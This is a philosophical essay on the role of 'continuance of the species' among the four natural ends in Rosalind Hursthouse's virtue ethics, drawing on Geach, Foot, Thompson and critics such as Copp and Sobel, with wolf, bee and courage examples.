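# Continuance of the Species as an End in Rosalind Hursthouse's Virtue Ethics

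## Judging a living thing as good of its kind

Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) is one of the first systematic books on modern virtue ethics, the approach in moral philosophy that centres on character rather than duties or consequences. In the last part, Hursthouse judges human beings partly as a naturalist might judge wolves, by whether their traits serve certain ends, including the continuance of the species. On such a theory, anyone who would gladly see humanity replaced by something else seems to have a defective character, but it is a further question whether that follows.

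The answer depends on what Hursthouse means by a good human being. She is an ethical naturalist, which means she supports beliefs about which traits are virtues by appeal to human nature. Sascha Settegast's *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* quotes her description of this project as "the enterprise of basing ethics in some way on considerations of human nature". Her method comes mostly from earlier work on the word "good" and on how people describe living things.

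### The noun sets the standard

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive adjectives, meaning that how they describe a thing depends on the noun they modify. "Red" is different, because a red car is a thing that is red and is a car. If one person sees a red shape in the distance and a sharper-eyed but colour-blind friend sees that the shape is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn in the same way that it is a good car, by combining the information that it is good with the information that it is a car. "Good" works more like "big" in "a big flea". A big flea is not a big animal, and "big" indicates a size only when we know that it is being applied to fleas.

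A good knife is good by the standard for knives. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for cannot tell a good one from a bad one, and Geach's explanation was that this person does not yet know what "hygrometer" means. Some Oxford philosophers of the time had argued that "good" must mainly commend things rather than describe them, because the features of a good knife have nothing in common with those of a good stomach. Geach replied that "the square of" is not ambiguous, even though there is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square. Once somebody names a number, its square is fixed. In the same way, once the noun is in place, what counts as good does not depend on the speaker's tastes. A shepherd might prefer a lame wolf, but that does not make it a good wolf.

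Geach thought that some nouns, such as "event", are too empty to supply a standard of goodness. He held that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but that it makes no sense to ask whether it was simply a good or bad event. If he was right, it also makes no sense to ask whether the end of humanity would be simply a bad event. We can still ask whom it would harm, and whether a person who wants it is a good human being. Hursthouse's theory bears on the second question.

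Many philosophers think Geach went too far. Almotahari and Hosein, in *Is anything just plain good?* (2014), describe how he and later Judith Jarvis Thomson used the point against consequentialism, which requires calling outcomes good without any such noun, and they cite several writers who have objected. Hursthouse probably doesn't need that larger argument. Her theory needs "good human being" to take its standard from "human being", which could be true even if the meaning of "good" doesn't always depend on a noun.

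It is harder to explain why the noun should be "human being", since each of us is also a mammal, a person and a member of some local group. Settegast collects the replies. A lion is a good mammal only by being a good lion, much as a chair is a good piece of furniture only by being a good chair. Hursthouse thinks that "person", if it means only "self-conscious being", is too thin to provide the standards by which people judge one another. Someone who would welcome other self-conscious beings in humanity's place may well feel that "person" was the right noun, and would then disagree with Hursthouse before she has said anything about species.

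Geach admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the step from "knife" to "good knife". He thought it possible, but did not try to explain what makes a human action good. Philippa Foot (1920–2010), the Oxford philosopher whose work Hursthouse draws on most, approached the problem through plants and animals.

### How the wolf lives

Wolves, unlike knives, aren't made for a purpose, so the standard for a good wolf has to come from somewhere else. Foot relied on an account by her student Michael Thompson, whose *The Representation of Life* (1995) starts from the nature documentary. Thompson uses the bobcat as his example, but a wolf works as well. A narrator might say that the wolf hunts in packs and that the mother nurses her pups for several weeks. If the pups on screen die in June and the crew films another litter for the rest of the summer, the crew deceives nobody,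 because the film isn't about those particular pups. The same switch would be deceptive in a biography of one wolf.

Thompson calls what the narrator says a natural-historical judgment. Its standard form is "the S is (or has, or does) F", and its subject is a life form, the characteristic way of living of a kind of organism. He mainly argues that such a judgment is not a disguised statement of some more familiar type. "The wolf hunts in packs" does not mean that every wolf does, since there are lone wolves, or even that most do. Thompson's best example is the mayfly, which breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die long before they breed.

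Thompson objects to reading "wolves hunt in packs" as a claim about what wolves do under normal conditions, when nothing interferes, because one has to know how wolves live before one can say what counts as interference. A pup left alone wastes away, and a pup with a nursing mother grows. No one regards the milk as interference with the pup's normal development, but only because everyone already knows that nursing is part of a wolf's life.

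These judgments also combine in a way that statistics do not. If the wolf is F and the wolf is G, then the wolf is both F and G, and by going on like this one can build up a description that no actual wolf, living or dead, has ever fitted completely. (If most wolves are F and most are G, it does not follow that most are both.)

Out of this Thompson gets a rule for natural defect, a failing in an individual measured against the life form of its own kind:

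- The S is F.
- This S is not F.
- So this S is defective in that it is not F.

A wolf that will not hunt with the pack is defective in that respect. Thompson contrasts this judgment with the inference that a wolf is odd because it lacks a feature most wolves have. The habits of most wolves have little to do with this wolf. But Thompson says the life of *the wolf* has "everything" to do with it, because to see the animal as a wolf, or its movements as hunting, is already to think of it as living that kind of life. The same judgments would apply even to the last wolf alive, because it would still be a wolf.

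The rule is too strict as it stands, and Foot loosened it in *Natural Goodness* (2001). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) gives her example of a blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head. If the bird gets on with its life just as well, it looks different but has no defect. Lacking a feature is a defect only if the feature has a function in the life of the kind. A defect can also harm others instead of the animal that has it. Levy (2009) recounts Foot's case of the free-riding wolf, which eats with the pack but does not help with the hunt. The wolf is defective even if it is sleek and well fed. The judgment also does not depend on what happens on a particular day, so a slow deer is defective even if it was the swift one that ran into the trap that day.

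People explain what a feature does for a living thing with "in order to" sentences, such as "the wolf hunts in packs in order to bring down large prey." Thompson points out that both halves of such a sentence state facts about wolves, and that neither refers to anybody's intentions. Even if a god had created some animal to secure a supply of pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela, the fur would do the same thing in the animal's own life. He adds that these sentences are not hypotheses about natural selection either. Hursthouse's "ends" are best taken in this sense, so a wolf's feeding its pups can have the continuance of the species as an end even though the wolf has no plan for the future of wolves.

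Whether any of this is compatible with modern biology is still disputed. Critics object that Foot and Thompson treat organisms and fairly stable life forms as basic, while evolutionary theory gives priority to things that change over time, such as genes. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Foot, their defenders reply that biologists cannot identify an organism without judgments of this form. That reply seems to me to show, at most, that we need such judgments to describe organisms.

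[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should be deleted. In its place read: "If the reply works, it shows that people need life forms to describe animals, and it takes further argument to show that humans have reason to live by theirs."]

Foot applied the idea to human beings. Humans act on reasons, so they can be defective in a way no wolf can, by responding badly to reasons. Foot considers vice a natural defect of this kind. It lies in the will, which is why people blame a cruel man but not a lame wolf.

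### Virtues and the reasons that go with them

*On Virtue Ethics* came out two years before *Natural Goodness*, though Foot had already sketched her view in papers from the 1990s. Hursthouse asks why virtuous people are right to treat the considerations they act on as good reasons.

Hursthouse takes a virtue to be much more than a habit of doing the right thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes it as a trait more deeply rooted than being a tea-drinker, one that shapes what a person notices, feels and wants as well as what she does. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheats get caught is not yet honest. An honest person avoids making a false statement because it would be a lie. She also prefers honest friends, raises her children to be honest, and is not amused by certain stories of successful fraud.

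Each virtue therefore has characteristic reasons on which a person with that virtue acts. Settegast gives examples: "I promised her" for justice, "You need this more than I do" for compassion, and "I still have to drive" for temperance. None of these reasons mentions virtue or the human species. But a virtue involves feelings as well as actions, so a person's character can be judged even when he does nothing, for example if he is merely pleased at the thought of humanity's end.

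Hursthouse claims that the virtues benefit the person who has them and make that person a good human being. The benefit is *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for flourishing or true happiness. She considers virtue the most reliable route to it but not a guarantee, since bad luck can still ruin an honest life. Her case for honesty rests on everyday observations. Lies destroy the trust that friendship needs, other people usually find out in the end, and a truthful person does not have to guard her words.

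### Repairs at sea

An immoralist will reply that lying is easy with a little practice, that most people are trusting, and that true friendship is a myth anyway. Hursthouse does not think a survey could settle this disagreement, because it is about what she calls "ethical but non-evaluative beliefs about human nature and how human life goes", and a person's upbringing and moral outlook already influence those beliefs.

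Hursthouse agrees with the philosopher John McDowell that people can test their ethical beliefs only from within an ethical outlook, using other ethical beliefs they already hold. She borrows Otto Neurath's comparison of revising beliefs to repairing a ship on the open sea. Because the sailors cannot put into dry dock, they must replace one plank at a time while standing on the others, though they may eventually replace every plank. Someone who doubts that honesty is a virtue can likewise examine that belief against what she thinks about friendship, trust and raising children, and can later examine any of those beliefs in the same way.

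Hursthouse's method examines ethical beliefs only from within an existing outlook, so one worry is that people who use it will go on trusting mistaken beliefs. Settegast answers on Hursthouse's behalf that the method allows an outlook to change completely over time, given good enough reasons at each step. This meets the charge that the method can only repeat inherited prejudice, but it does not guarantee that people who start with different outlooks will end up with the same one. Nor does Hursthouse offer a proof that would persuade an immoralist regardless of his other beliefs.

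Hursthouse does not derive ethics from biology. She thinks a purely scientific description of human beings contains too little to support the detail of ethical life, and in *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* (Hursthouse, 2012) she denies that Foot's naturalism was ever meant as a foundation of that kind. On her view, the fact that humans reproduce as wolves do is not enough to show that a person who welcomes humanity's replacement is vicious. Any such conclusion must hold up against everything else a decent person believes.

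Neurath's image does not show how to tell a sound ethical belief from an unsound one. Hursthouse looks for a way to do this by returning to the example of wolves and to the four ends by which she thinks people already judge social animals.

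## The four ends and what continuance of the species asks of an animal

Hursthouse begins with plants, which have the fewest aspects to evaluate. We judge a plant by its parts, such as roots and leaves, and its operations, such as taking up water or turning towards the light. On her account, a plant is good if its parts and operations serve two ends: its own survival and the continuance of its species. Shallow roots are a defect in an oak because they make it likely to blow over. A rhododendron that never flowers may live as long as its neighbours, but it is also defective, because flowering is part of how rhododendrons reproduce.

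Many animals also act, and some have emotions and desires, so Hursthouse adds these to the aspects, the features of a living thing that people evaluate. For animals that can suffer, she also adds a third end, the enjoyment and freedom from pain characteristic of their kind. Such an animal might live long and breed well while in constant pain, but nobody who knew about the pain would say that all was well with it. For animals that live in groups, she adds a fourth end, the good functioning of the group.

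| Living thing | Aspects | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts; operations | Individual survival; continuance of the species |
| Animals that act and feel | Parts; operations; actions; emotions and desires | Individual survival; continuance of the species; characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain |
| Social animals | Parts; operations; actions; emotions and desires | Individual survival; continuance of the species; characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain; good functioning of the social group |

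Hursthouse intends the last row for the more sophisticated social species, such as wolves. According to *on virtue ethics 09*, a reader's notes on the chapter, she regards the resulting verdicts as objective in the way that botany and zoology are, but grants that they are imprecise and hold only for the most part.

In *Morality and Virtue*, a critical review of recent work on the virtues, Copp and Sobel (2004) interpret Hursthouse's "good functioning of the social group" in terms of the other three ends. On their reading, a social animal is good to the extent that its aspects serve those ends in the group generally, and not just in its own life. This does not require a pack to have a good of its own, apart from the good of the wolves in it.

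### A wolf and a bee

A she-wolf's teeth, digestion and fear of an elk's hooves keep her alive. When she carries meat back to the den, she serves the continuance of wolves, even if the pups are not hers. (In most packs a single pair breeds, and the older offspring help to feed the litter.) If she has an abscess in her jaw, or takes no pleasure in play or company, she falls short in enjoyment and freedom from pain. By hunting with the others, she helps the pack to function. Foot's free-riding wolf survives well and probably enjoys itself, but it fails the pack by making every other wolf a little less likely to eat.

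The bee is a harder case. Geach wrote in *The Virtues* (1977) that "an individual bee may perish by stinging, all the same bees need stings". When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, the barbed sting usually stays in the skin and the bee dies. If individual survival were the only end, the sting would be a bad thing for a bee to have. But a colony whose workers would not sting would soon lose its honey and young to raiders, so the sting serves both the colony and the continuance of honeybees. Enjoyment and freedom from pain are relevant only if bees feel anything, which scientists still dispute.

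Hursthouse therefore has to judge an animal by all four ends together. A good sting can kill the bee that uses it, and a wolf that always hangs back from dangerous prey may live longest and still be a bad wolf. She gives no weights for settling conflicts between the ends. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command*, which summarises the philosopher John Hare, she concedes that it is sometimes indeterminate whether an animal is a good one overall. She also allows that an animal with every endowment it should have may live badly because of its circumstances.

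An animal must also serve these ends in the way characteristic of its species. Snails protect themselves by withdrawing into their shells, so a thin shell is a defect in a snail but slowness is not, even though speed would help it escape. Likewise, a male polar bear is not defective for taking no part in raising cubs, because male polar bears do not raise cubs.

Copp and Sobel think this condition comes close to treating every difference as a defect. They imagine a snail with an uncharacteristic but wonderful shell, much stronger than other snails' shells but no heavier. They also see no defect in an imagined snail quick enough to outrun one of its predators. In *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, Land (2019) discusses a deer that avoids predators through camouflage instead of speed. Land thinks Foot must deny that the camouflage makes it a good deer, since it helps the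 animal only by accident and is not part of how deer live.

Foot's example of a blue tit that gets on just as well without its patch suggests an answer to the snail case, since a snail with a better shell gets on better. The deer case is harder, because it seems odd to give the deer's camouflage no weight if it works as reliably as other deer's speed. Hursthouse's wording is somewhat strict here, and she would do best to use the characteristic way of life as a guide to where defects are likely, without assuming that every departure from it is a defect.

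### What has to continue

An animal can be a good member of its species without breeding, even though continuance of the species is one of the ends by which Hursthouse evaluates it. Worker bees normally leave reproduction to the queen, and most of the wolves in a pack may have no pups in a given year. It would be absurd to call nearly every bee in a hive defective for that reason. Hursthouse also evaluates how well an animal's aspects fit it for its life, not what it achieves, so a healthy wolf that never finds a mate is unlucky rather than defective.

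Hursthouse does not take "continuance of the species" to mean the spread of an animal's genes. In chapter 11 of *On Virtue Ethics*, she denies that her evaluations rank living things simply "as replicators of their genes".

Taken at face value, her words refer to wolves continuing to exist. Hursthouse (2009) uses similar words about people in *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism*, a later reply to the philosopher Brad Hooker, where she gives one of the four ends as the continuance of the human species, rather than having children or the survival of a family line.

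When we judge a wolf by the continuance of its species, it makes more sense to ask what its traits do in the life of wolves than whether the species would die out without it. Hardly any single wolf affects whether wolves survive, so the second question wouldn't help us tell which wolves are good. Feeding pups is part of how one generation of wolves follows another, and a wolf disposed to feed them is fit to play its part in that, even in a year when all the pups starve. Continuance also doesn't require as many wolves as possible, since a species can continue without growing.

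Lawrence Johnson argued in 2003 that a species is itself a living being with interests distinct from those of its members. If so, the continuance of *Canis lupus* might be good for the species itself. Sandler and Crane rebutted this argument step by step in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species* (2006).

Johnson starts from a view popular among philosophers of biology, that a species is one scattered thing with organisms as its parts, rather than a class of similar organisms. Sandler and Crane accept this but point out that a Styrofoam cup is also one thing with parts, and it has no interests. Johnson also claims that a species is alive, because it takes in energy and keeps itself within a favourable range of states. Sandler and Crane reply that a species holds together far more loosely than an organism and has no fixed range of states to keep to, since it can evolve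 unpredictably. If we stretch the word "living" to cover species, it is no longer clear that everything living has interests.

Even if *Canis lupus* has interests as a species, staying as it is can't always be one of them, because a species that doesn't adapt when its surroundings change may die out. The most plausible interests Sandler and Crane can find for a species are large numbers, a long existence and the ability to adapt. These have little to do with a good life for a wolf. The species does not run in a pack or feel pain, and it could be numerous and long-lasting while individual wolves were miserable.

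The fact that something has interests also doesn't imply that anyone ought to care about them, as Sandler and Crane illustrate with an oak in the backyard. Johnson tries to fill this gap by appealing to character. He speculates that indifference to humanity's future prospects is "a sign of a not fully healthy character". One might bring a similar charge against a person who welcomes humanity's replacement. Sandler and Crane ask which virtue the indifferent person lacks, and the best candidate they find is respect for life. But a person who respects living things simply because they are alive has the same reason to respect wolves and even *E. coli*, so this virtue cannot explain a special concern for *Homo sapiens*.

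Some philosophers still defend the idea that a species can fare well or badly. Atkins (2024), in *Species' Wellbeing, Counterfactual Comparative Harm, and the Non-Identity Problem*, uses it to explain what is wrong with climate change. Some future people will exist only because of climate change, so it doesn't seem to make them worse off. Atkins argues that the species would have existed anyway, so it can be made worse off. This argument works only if a species has well-being, which Sandler and Crane doubt. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* proposes a middle position, on which the good of a species is what benefits its members collectively, as parts of the species.

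Hursthouse evaluates the individual wolf, and her scheme neither has nor needs a premise about what is good for the species *Canis lupus*. Her text best supports the plain reading, on which the end is that there continue to be members of the species, and an animal's traits are good partly because they contribute to this end. If her theory condemns a person who welcomes the end of humanity, the reason will not be that he wrongs the species itself.

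### What natural selection favours

Biologists may still object that animals don't live for the sake of their species. *on virtue ethics 09* argues that there is no evidence that social animals care about their species as a whole, and suggests replacing the species end with the survival of one's children and kin.

The theory of natural selection strengthens the complaint. If some wolves had fewer pups in lean years so that the deer could recover, every wolf in the area would gain from the extra deer, including those that kept breeding as before, and the unrestrained wolves would leave more descendants. If restraint is inherited, it would become rarer in that population, however useful it would be to wolves in the long run. Male lions are a real example of the same conflict. When they take over a pride, they often kill the young cubs, so the mothers can breed again sooner. A male may leave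 more offspring this way, but it is hard to see how the killing helps lions to continue.

Bloomfield, in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, adopts the view that selection can act on groups as well as through competition between individuals or genes, so a pack of cooperative wolves might do better than a pack of selfish ones. If so, it is less surprising that some animals have traits that serve their group. But a pack is much smaller than a species, and a pack may prosper by driving out other packs.

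In chapter 11, Hursthouse replies that her evaluations are "'Aristotelian' rather than Darwinian" and have their own standard. Foot makes a similar distinction. Whether a feature is an adaptation depends on the history of the species, whereas its function, in Foot's sense, is the part it plays in the lives of the animals that have it now. Wolves feed their pups, and that is how the pups become grown wolves. This is true whatever selection favoured in the past, and it doesn't require any wolf to care about wolves in general.

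The reply answers the charge that Hursthouse has her biology wrong. Settegast's review of *Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue* observes that Foot's early critics judged her talk of species and life forms by the standards of scientific biology and, unsurprisingly, found it wanting. But Hursthouse's standard and the evolutionary biologist's can disagree about actual animals, and someone who prefers her verdict then needs a reason. If a male lion spares the cubs of a pride he has just taken over, an evolutionary biologist may say that he is doing badly. By the four ends there seems to be nothing wrong with him, unless killing cubs is part of the characteristic way that lions live, in which case Hursthouse has to explain which end it serves.

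### Whose standard it is

Copp and Sobel think Hursthouse suggests that her list of four ends has a scientific status, and they reply that scientists who study animals could use several different lists. An evolutionary biologist would probably say that an animal functions well when it maximises its expected genetic contribution to future generations. It might do this by caring for close relatives, even if that harmed it somewhat and did not benefit the species at large. A naturalist might judge escaped parrots by the standard of parrots in their historical range, and so count as defects the habits that let the escaped parrots survive in a new place. A vet who cared about animals as doctors care about patients might disapprove of alarm calls, because they put the caller at risk. Hursthouse would presumably approve of the calls, because they protect the group.

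One can defend Hursthouse as describing how people already judge animals, without making any claim about how evolution works. Gardeners and zookeepers do notice whether an animal is healthy, can rear young, is in distress and gets on with the others, so this seems a fair description of much ordinary judgement. It also leaves room for other standards, since a wolf can be a good specimen by the four ends and still be poor at replicating its genes. Land makes much the same point about Foot, that an organism can belong both to a biological kind whose function is to spread genes and to a species in Foot's sense, whose function is to survive and reproduce.

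This defence raises a problem, however, because Foot and Hursthouse want the animal cases to help us understand what makes a human being good. Copp and Sobel suspect that Foot and Hursthouse chose their way of evaluating animals, out of the many available, because it resembles their view of human goodness. If so, the comparison with wolves can illustrate their view of morality, but it can't support that view against somebody who rejects it.

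Copp and Sobel seem to be right about this. Their point does less damage to Hursthouse's view than it would to an attempt to prove ethics from zoology, because she thinks people can test their ethical beliefs only from within an ethical outlook. She can still use the example of wolves to put her beliefs in order. But someone who already thinks it doesn't matter whether the human species continues will not learn otherwise from a list of the ends that serve wolves.

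Another argument against Hursthouse starts from evolved functions. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, so there must be something that hearts are supposed to do. One influential theory explains this by selection. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood because pumping is how past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce. On the philosopher Robert Cummins's rival theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the workings of a larger system. Critics say this gives no standard for what the part *ought* to do. If they are right, a naturalist who wants standards in nature should adopt the selection theory, but selection can favour terrible things.

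The worst example is Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's hypothesis, in *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), that rape is an adaptation in men who cannot otherwise find mates. Their evidence is weak. Rape seldom leads to conception, for instance, and many victims are children or past childbearing age. But the objection requires only that the hypothesis could be true, because if it were, a man who could not otherwise find a mate and did not rape would be malfunctioning.

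A similar problem arises with culture. Between about 1820 and 1860 the Nuer of southern Sudan expanded into the lands of the Dinka, killing many and absorbing others. The Nuer kept larger herds, demanded a bride-price of at least 22 cows and organised themselves by descent through the male line. Partly because of these customs, they could often put twice as many men into a raid as the Dinka. If customs get their functions from the effects that made them spread, then a Nuer tribe that left the Dinka in peace would have been defective.

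Hursthouse and Foot can answer that they never meant "function" in this sense. Their critics say that this gives up on naturalism and brings back something like a mysterious life force, but that seems too quick. Bloomfield, who thinks that Foot and Hursthouse wrongly leave biology out, wants to base morality on biological function, and holds that most current theories of function would do, including some that do not look to past selection. He also understands fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce, so if lightning kills one of two equally fit twins, the survivor was luckier but no fitter. This is close to Hursthouse's distinction between an animal's endowments and what happens to it. Eckert (2025) replies to the classic objections to Foot by drawing on the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, who considers the goals of organisms a respectable subject for science. Such work may well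 show that living things have goals, but it would take more to show that the continuance of the species is one of them.

Considering the four ends together also helps with the first example, rape, which causes severe suffering and destroys the trust that a group depends on. A disposition to it would therefore be a defect even if it led to more births. The Nuer raids are a harder case, because they served the raiders' own survival and their own groups, and the human species was in no danger. The four ends, as Hursthouse applies them to animals, give outsiders very little protection, so for humans she has to rely on what reason adds to the scheme.

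### Why the species

Copp and Sobel also ask why, even if we must evaluate a wolf as a member of some kind, that kind should be its species. The wolf also belongs to a genus and a local population, and it has a particular genotype, the set of genes it carries. The choice of kind affects what has to continue. If the kind were the local population, the end would be the continuance of the wolves in this valley, and the human counterpart might be the continuance of one's own people. If the kind for us were "rational agent", the standard could be met in a world without humans, as long as other rational agents lived there.

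The earlier reply about lions and mammals deals fairly well with broader kinds, since "mammal" alone does not tell us whether to look for fins or paws. The same goes for a genus whose species live in different ways. A genotype, however, fits the individual too closely. If we judged a wolf born blind because of its genes by its genotype, it would be a perfectly good specimen, and we could not call its inherited blindness a defect.

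Local populations are more difficult. According to *on virtue ethics 09*, Hursthouse allows that we may sometimes need to evaluate animals by subspecies. That is sensible, since a wolf in the high Arctic needs a thicker coat than one in the desert. But if the standard varies by subspecies, she needs a reason why the species, rather than the subspecies, should continue. She could say that Arctic and desert wolves have different ways of living as wolves. Copp and Sobel would presumably ask why we shouldn't say that they live as two kinds of animal.

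Foot says that "life form" might be a better term than "species". Copp and Sobel don't think this helps, because it is not clear how a life form differs from a species or why we should judge animals by it. Thompson argues that we can't see something as alive without placing it in a life form. Copp and Sobel are not persuaded, and they don't see how his argument would make species membership matter morally. *Species natures* sketches a position on which we do presuppose life forms when we describe organisms, but project them onto nature. If that is right, describing wolves in terms of a life form does not amount to discovering a standard in the wolves.

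Land offers Foot two other ways to give the species, in Foot's sense of the word, priority over other kinds. One is to say that an animal's membership of other kinds depends on its membership of its species. This is plausible for a wolf pack, since an animal joins one by living as a wolf. It is less plausible for a genotype, because a wolf's genes partly explain how it lives.

Land's other proposal is about what gives an evaluation its point. Foot imagined people called tree-touchers, who have a usual way of touching trees. There are no good or bad tree-touchers, because touching trees has no point. Land argues that living things are different because they can benefit, so there is a point to evaluating a wolf by how well it lives as a wolf. This works best for survival and freedom from pain, which are good for the wolf itself. It works less well for the species end, because an old wolf past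 breeding may gain nothing from there being wolves a century from now. Bach Ho goes further and argues that a living thing's only ultimate end is to survive, as a living thing and not as a member of its species. The bee that dies when it stings looks like a problem for this view, but Ho's account is still an example of how one can take the needs of living things seriously without including the species.

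Evolutionary biology might still supply a reason to choose the species. Darwinian Conservatism's *Darwinian Support for Aristotelian Ethics* (2009) describes a movement of philosophers who see that biology as support for Aristotelian ethics, among them John Lemos in *Commonsense Darwinism* (2008). A Darwinian can point out that wolves inherit much the same bodies and needs from a shared ancestry and can breed with one another, so one description of how wolves live can cover animals in very different places. This makes the species a reasonable place to look for a standard, but we would still need to know why the persistence of this shared way of life should itself be one of the ends.

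A wolf that feeds the pack's pups helps the pups, the local population and the species all at once, so it makes little practical difference which of these the end concerns. People, however, can care about one without the others. A woman may care very much how her grandchildren fare and not mind whether there are human beings in ten thousand years.

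## How the four ends test a human character trait

A wolf cannot take up that woman's attitude, because it cannot think about how wolves live and decide which parts of that life matter. In chapter 10 of *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse asks how her scheme for wolves applies to an animal that can do this. She keeps the four ends but changes what is evaluated against them and what it means to serve them in the way characteristic of the species.

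### What reason adds and removes

Unlike a wolf, a human being can act for a reason and not only from inclination. A hungry man may leave the last of the bread because his sister has had none. Hursthouse treats this ability as a fifth aspect to be evaluated. She also excludes bodily health from the ethical evaluation of human beings, because bad kidneys make a wolf defective to that extent, but nobody thinks they make someone a bad man. According to Settegast, this leaves the aspects that upbringing and choice can shape: actions done for reasons, emotions and desires, and the occasional action from inclination, since that comes from a person's emotions.

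Christoph Halbig thinks that leaving out health breaks the continuity between judging humans and judging other living things, which threatens the theory's claim to be naturalistic. Settegast replies that the continuity was only ever a family resemblance, since plants and wolves already differ in their aspects and ends. That is true, but every step from plants to wolves added something to the scheme, and the step to humans is the first that removes anything. Hursthouse does have a good reason to leave out health, because without some such move, as Copp and Sobel point out, the theory would give physical defects the same moral significance as defects of reason. They add that defects of practical reason also differ from one another, since an intellectual disability is nothing like being evil. Foot deals with this by evaluating mainly what is voluntary.

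Hursthouse adds a third end for animals that can feel and a fourth for those that live in groups, but she adds no fifth for those that reason. *Virtue Ethics for Relational Beings* (Roy 2017) describes how quickly she dismisses the two traditional candidates. Preparing the soul for an afterlife would take her beyond naturalism, and she remarks that even philosophers have balked at Aristotle's choice, contemplation. Roy thinks she gave up on contemplation too soon, and the philosopher Ronald Sandler has proposed meaningfulness, knowledge and autonomy as other ends for rational beings. The number of ends affects how far the species end can settle whether a trait is good, because a trait might serve another end at the species' expense.

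### The human way of living

A naturalist can learn how wolves live by watching them, but watching people doesn't settle how they should live. People bring up their children in too many ways for anyone to list the characteristic ones, and they can examine and change any of them. Hursthouse agrees with feminists that what women have mostly done so far doesn't show what they are bound by nature to do.

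She concludes that human beings do have a characteristic way of living, but a very general one. It is "a rational way", by which she means "any way that we can rightly see as good", or as something we have reason to do. Slaveholders may have seen their way of life as good, but they were wrong, so it was not a rational way in Hursthouse's sense. Similarly, she holds that our characteristic enjoyments are those we can rightly endorse through reason, so a torturer cannot appeal to the third end to defend his pleasures.

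On this view most people probably don't live in the way characteristic of human beings. Hursthouse is untroubled by this and asks, "Does anyone think that most human beings are good human beings?" It would be odd to say the same about wolves, though Roy describes a case where it might be true of an animal. If a species were close to extinction and most of its members lived in zoos and were reluctant to mate there, we would learn how the species lives from the few still free. We have no corresponding group of humans to observe.

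Copp and Sobel complain that telling people to do what they can rightly see they have reason to do is not a theory, because people wanted to know what they have reason to do. Hursthouse answers that the four ends still substantially limit what can count as a virtue. Whether they do depends on the exact form of the test.

### What the test says

In chapter 10, a trait of character is a virtue in human beings if it meets two conditions:

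- For the most part, it fosters the four ends.
- It does so in a rational way, through considerations that we can rightly accept as reasons.

Hursthouse's example of piety shows why the second condition is needed. An atheist might grant that piety serves all four ends, perhaps because believers live longer, raise families and look after their neighbours. But the atheist would still deny that piety is a virtue, because she thinks there is no God and so the pious act on bad reasons.

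The test applies to traits, not single acts. To show that a gangster is a bad human being, one must first show that justice and charity are virtues, and then that he lacks them. It makes no difference how long he lives or how many children he has. Hursthouse makes the same point about vegetarianism in her reply to Brad Hooker, who had urged her in *The Collapse of Virtue Ethics* (2002) towards a kind of rule-consequentialism, the view that right acts follow the rules with the best overall results. Vegetarianism is a practice, not a trait, so the four ends don't test it directly. But compassion is a trait, and it may well require people to give up meat.

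Hursthouse says in the same article that courage may require someone to die for an animal or an alien. This partly answers one of Copp and Sobel's objections. They imagine a nonhuman creature as rational and nice as we are, and argue that by Hursthouse's standard we would be defective if we failed to exploit it fully whenever this served the four ends. But she would use the four ends to assess the character of someone who exploits decent creatures when it is useful, rather than each act of exploitation, and someone with that character is unlikely to be a good neighbour to other humans. Her answer is weaker if people can be reliably ruthless to outsiders and kind to one another, and the Nuer raiders may have come close to this.

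A trait also has to serve the four ends reasonably well as a whole. Hursthouse explains to Hooker that survival and enjoyment concern the person who has the trait, unlike the other two ends. A trait that kept its possessor safe and happy but harmed everyone around her would therefore fail. Settegast reports a doubt about whether any set of traits could serve all four ends. Bernard Williams thought that evolution had put human beings together piecemeal, with no overall purpose, so there may be no way of life in which all our needs and capacities fit together. Hursthouse replies that anyone who thinks about how to live already assumes that living well is possible. This explains why people have to hope that the four ends can be reconciled, but that hope could be mistaken.

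### Helping an end and not harming it

Hursthouse gives a weaker version of the test in her reply to Hooker, where she says that a virtuous trait must "conduce to, or at least not be inimical to" the four ends.

A trait conduces to an end if it helps to bring that end about. A trait that makes no difference to an end neither conduces to it nor is inimical to it. Aristotle counted ready wit as a virtue. Wit makes life more enjoyable and probably helps groups get along, but it is hard to see how it helps the human species to continue. If a virtue must conduce to all four ends, then wit is not a virtue, though it can still be one if a virtue need only avoid harming them.

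If a trait only had to avoid harming the four ends, almost any trait would pass. A lifelong fondness for stamps harms none of them, and nobody thinks it makes a person good. Hursthouse's clause makes most sense if it requires a virtue to help with at least some of the ends without harming the others.

On this reading, the species end works as a veto. It can disqualify a trait that threatens the continuance of humanity, but it doesn't count against a trait that has nothing to do with continuance. Anyone who uses the species end to object to a trait must therefore show that the trait threatens continuance, not just that another trait would serve it better.

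### Courage

Courage passes even the stronger version fairly easily. People who can't face danger or pain put off operations, give in to bullies and leave others to deal with the fire, so cowardice often harms the coward as well as his neighbours. Living in fear is not very enjoyable either. Courage also helps the species continue, much as the disposition to feed pups does among wolves. Human children are helpless for years and need adults willing to defend them, and for most of history giving birth was dangerous.

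But courage can get a person killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who refuse to name their comrades, knowing they will be executed for it. If a trait were inimical to survival whenever it led to someone's death, courage would fail the test. Hursthouse must mean that a trait is inimical to an end if it works against that end for the most part in ordinary human life. Courage passes by that standard, as the bee's sting did.

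Fearlessness can also let a bank robber do more harm than a timid man could. According to the encyclopedia, fearlessness is at best raw material for a virtue, because a person also needs practical wisdom, which includes knowing what is worth doing. So the trait that passes the test is a readiness to face danger in a good cause, and no one can work out which causes are good from the four ends alone. Hursthouse can accept this, because she never meant people to use the test without their other ethical beliefs.

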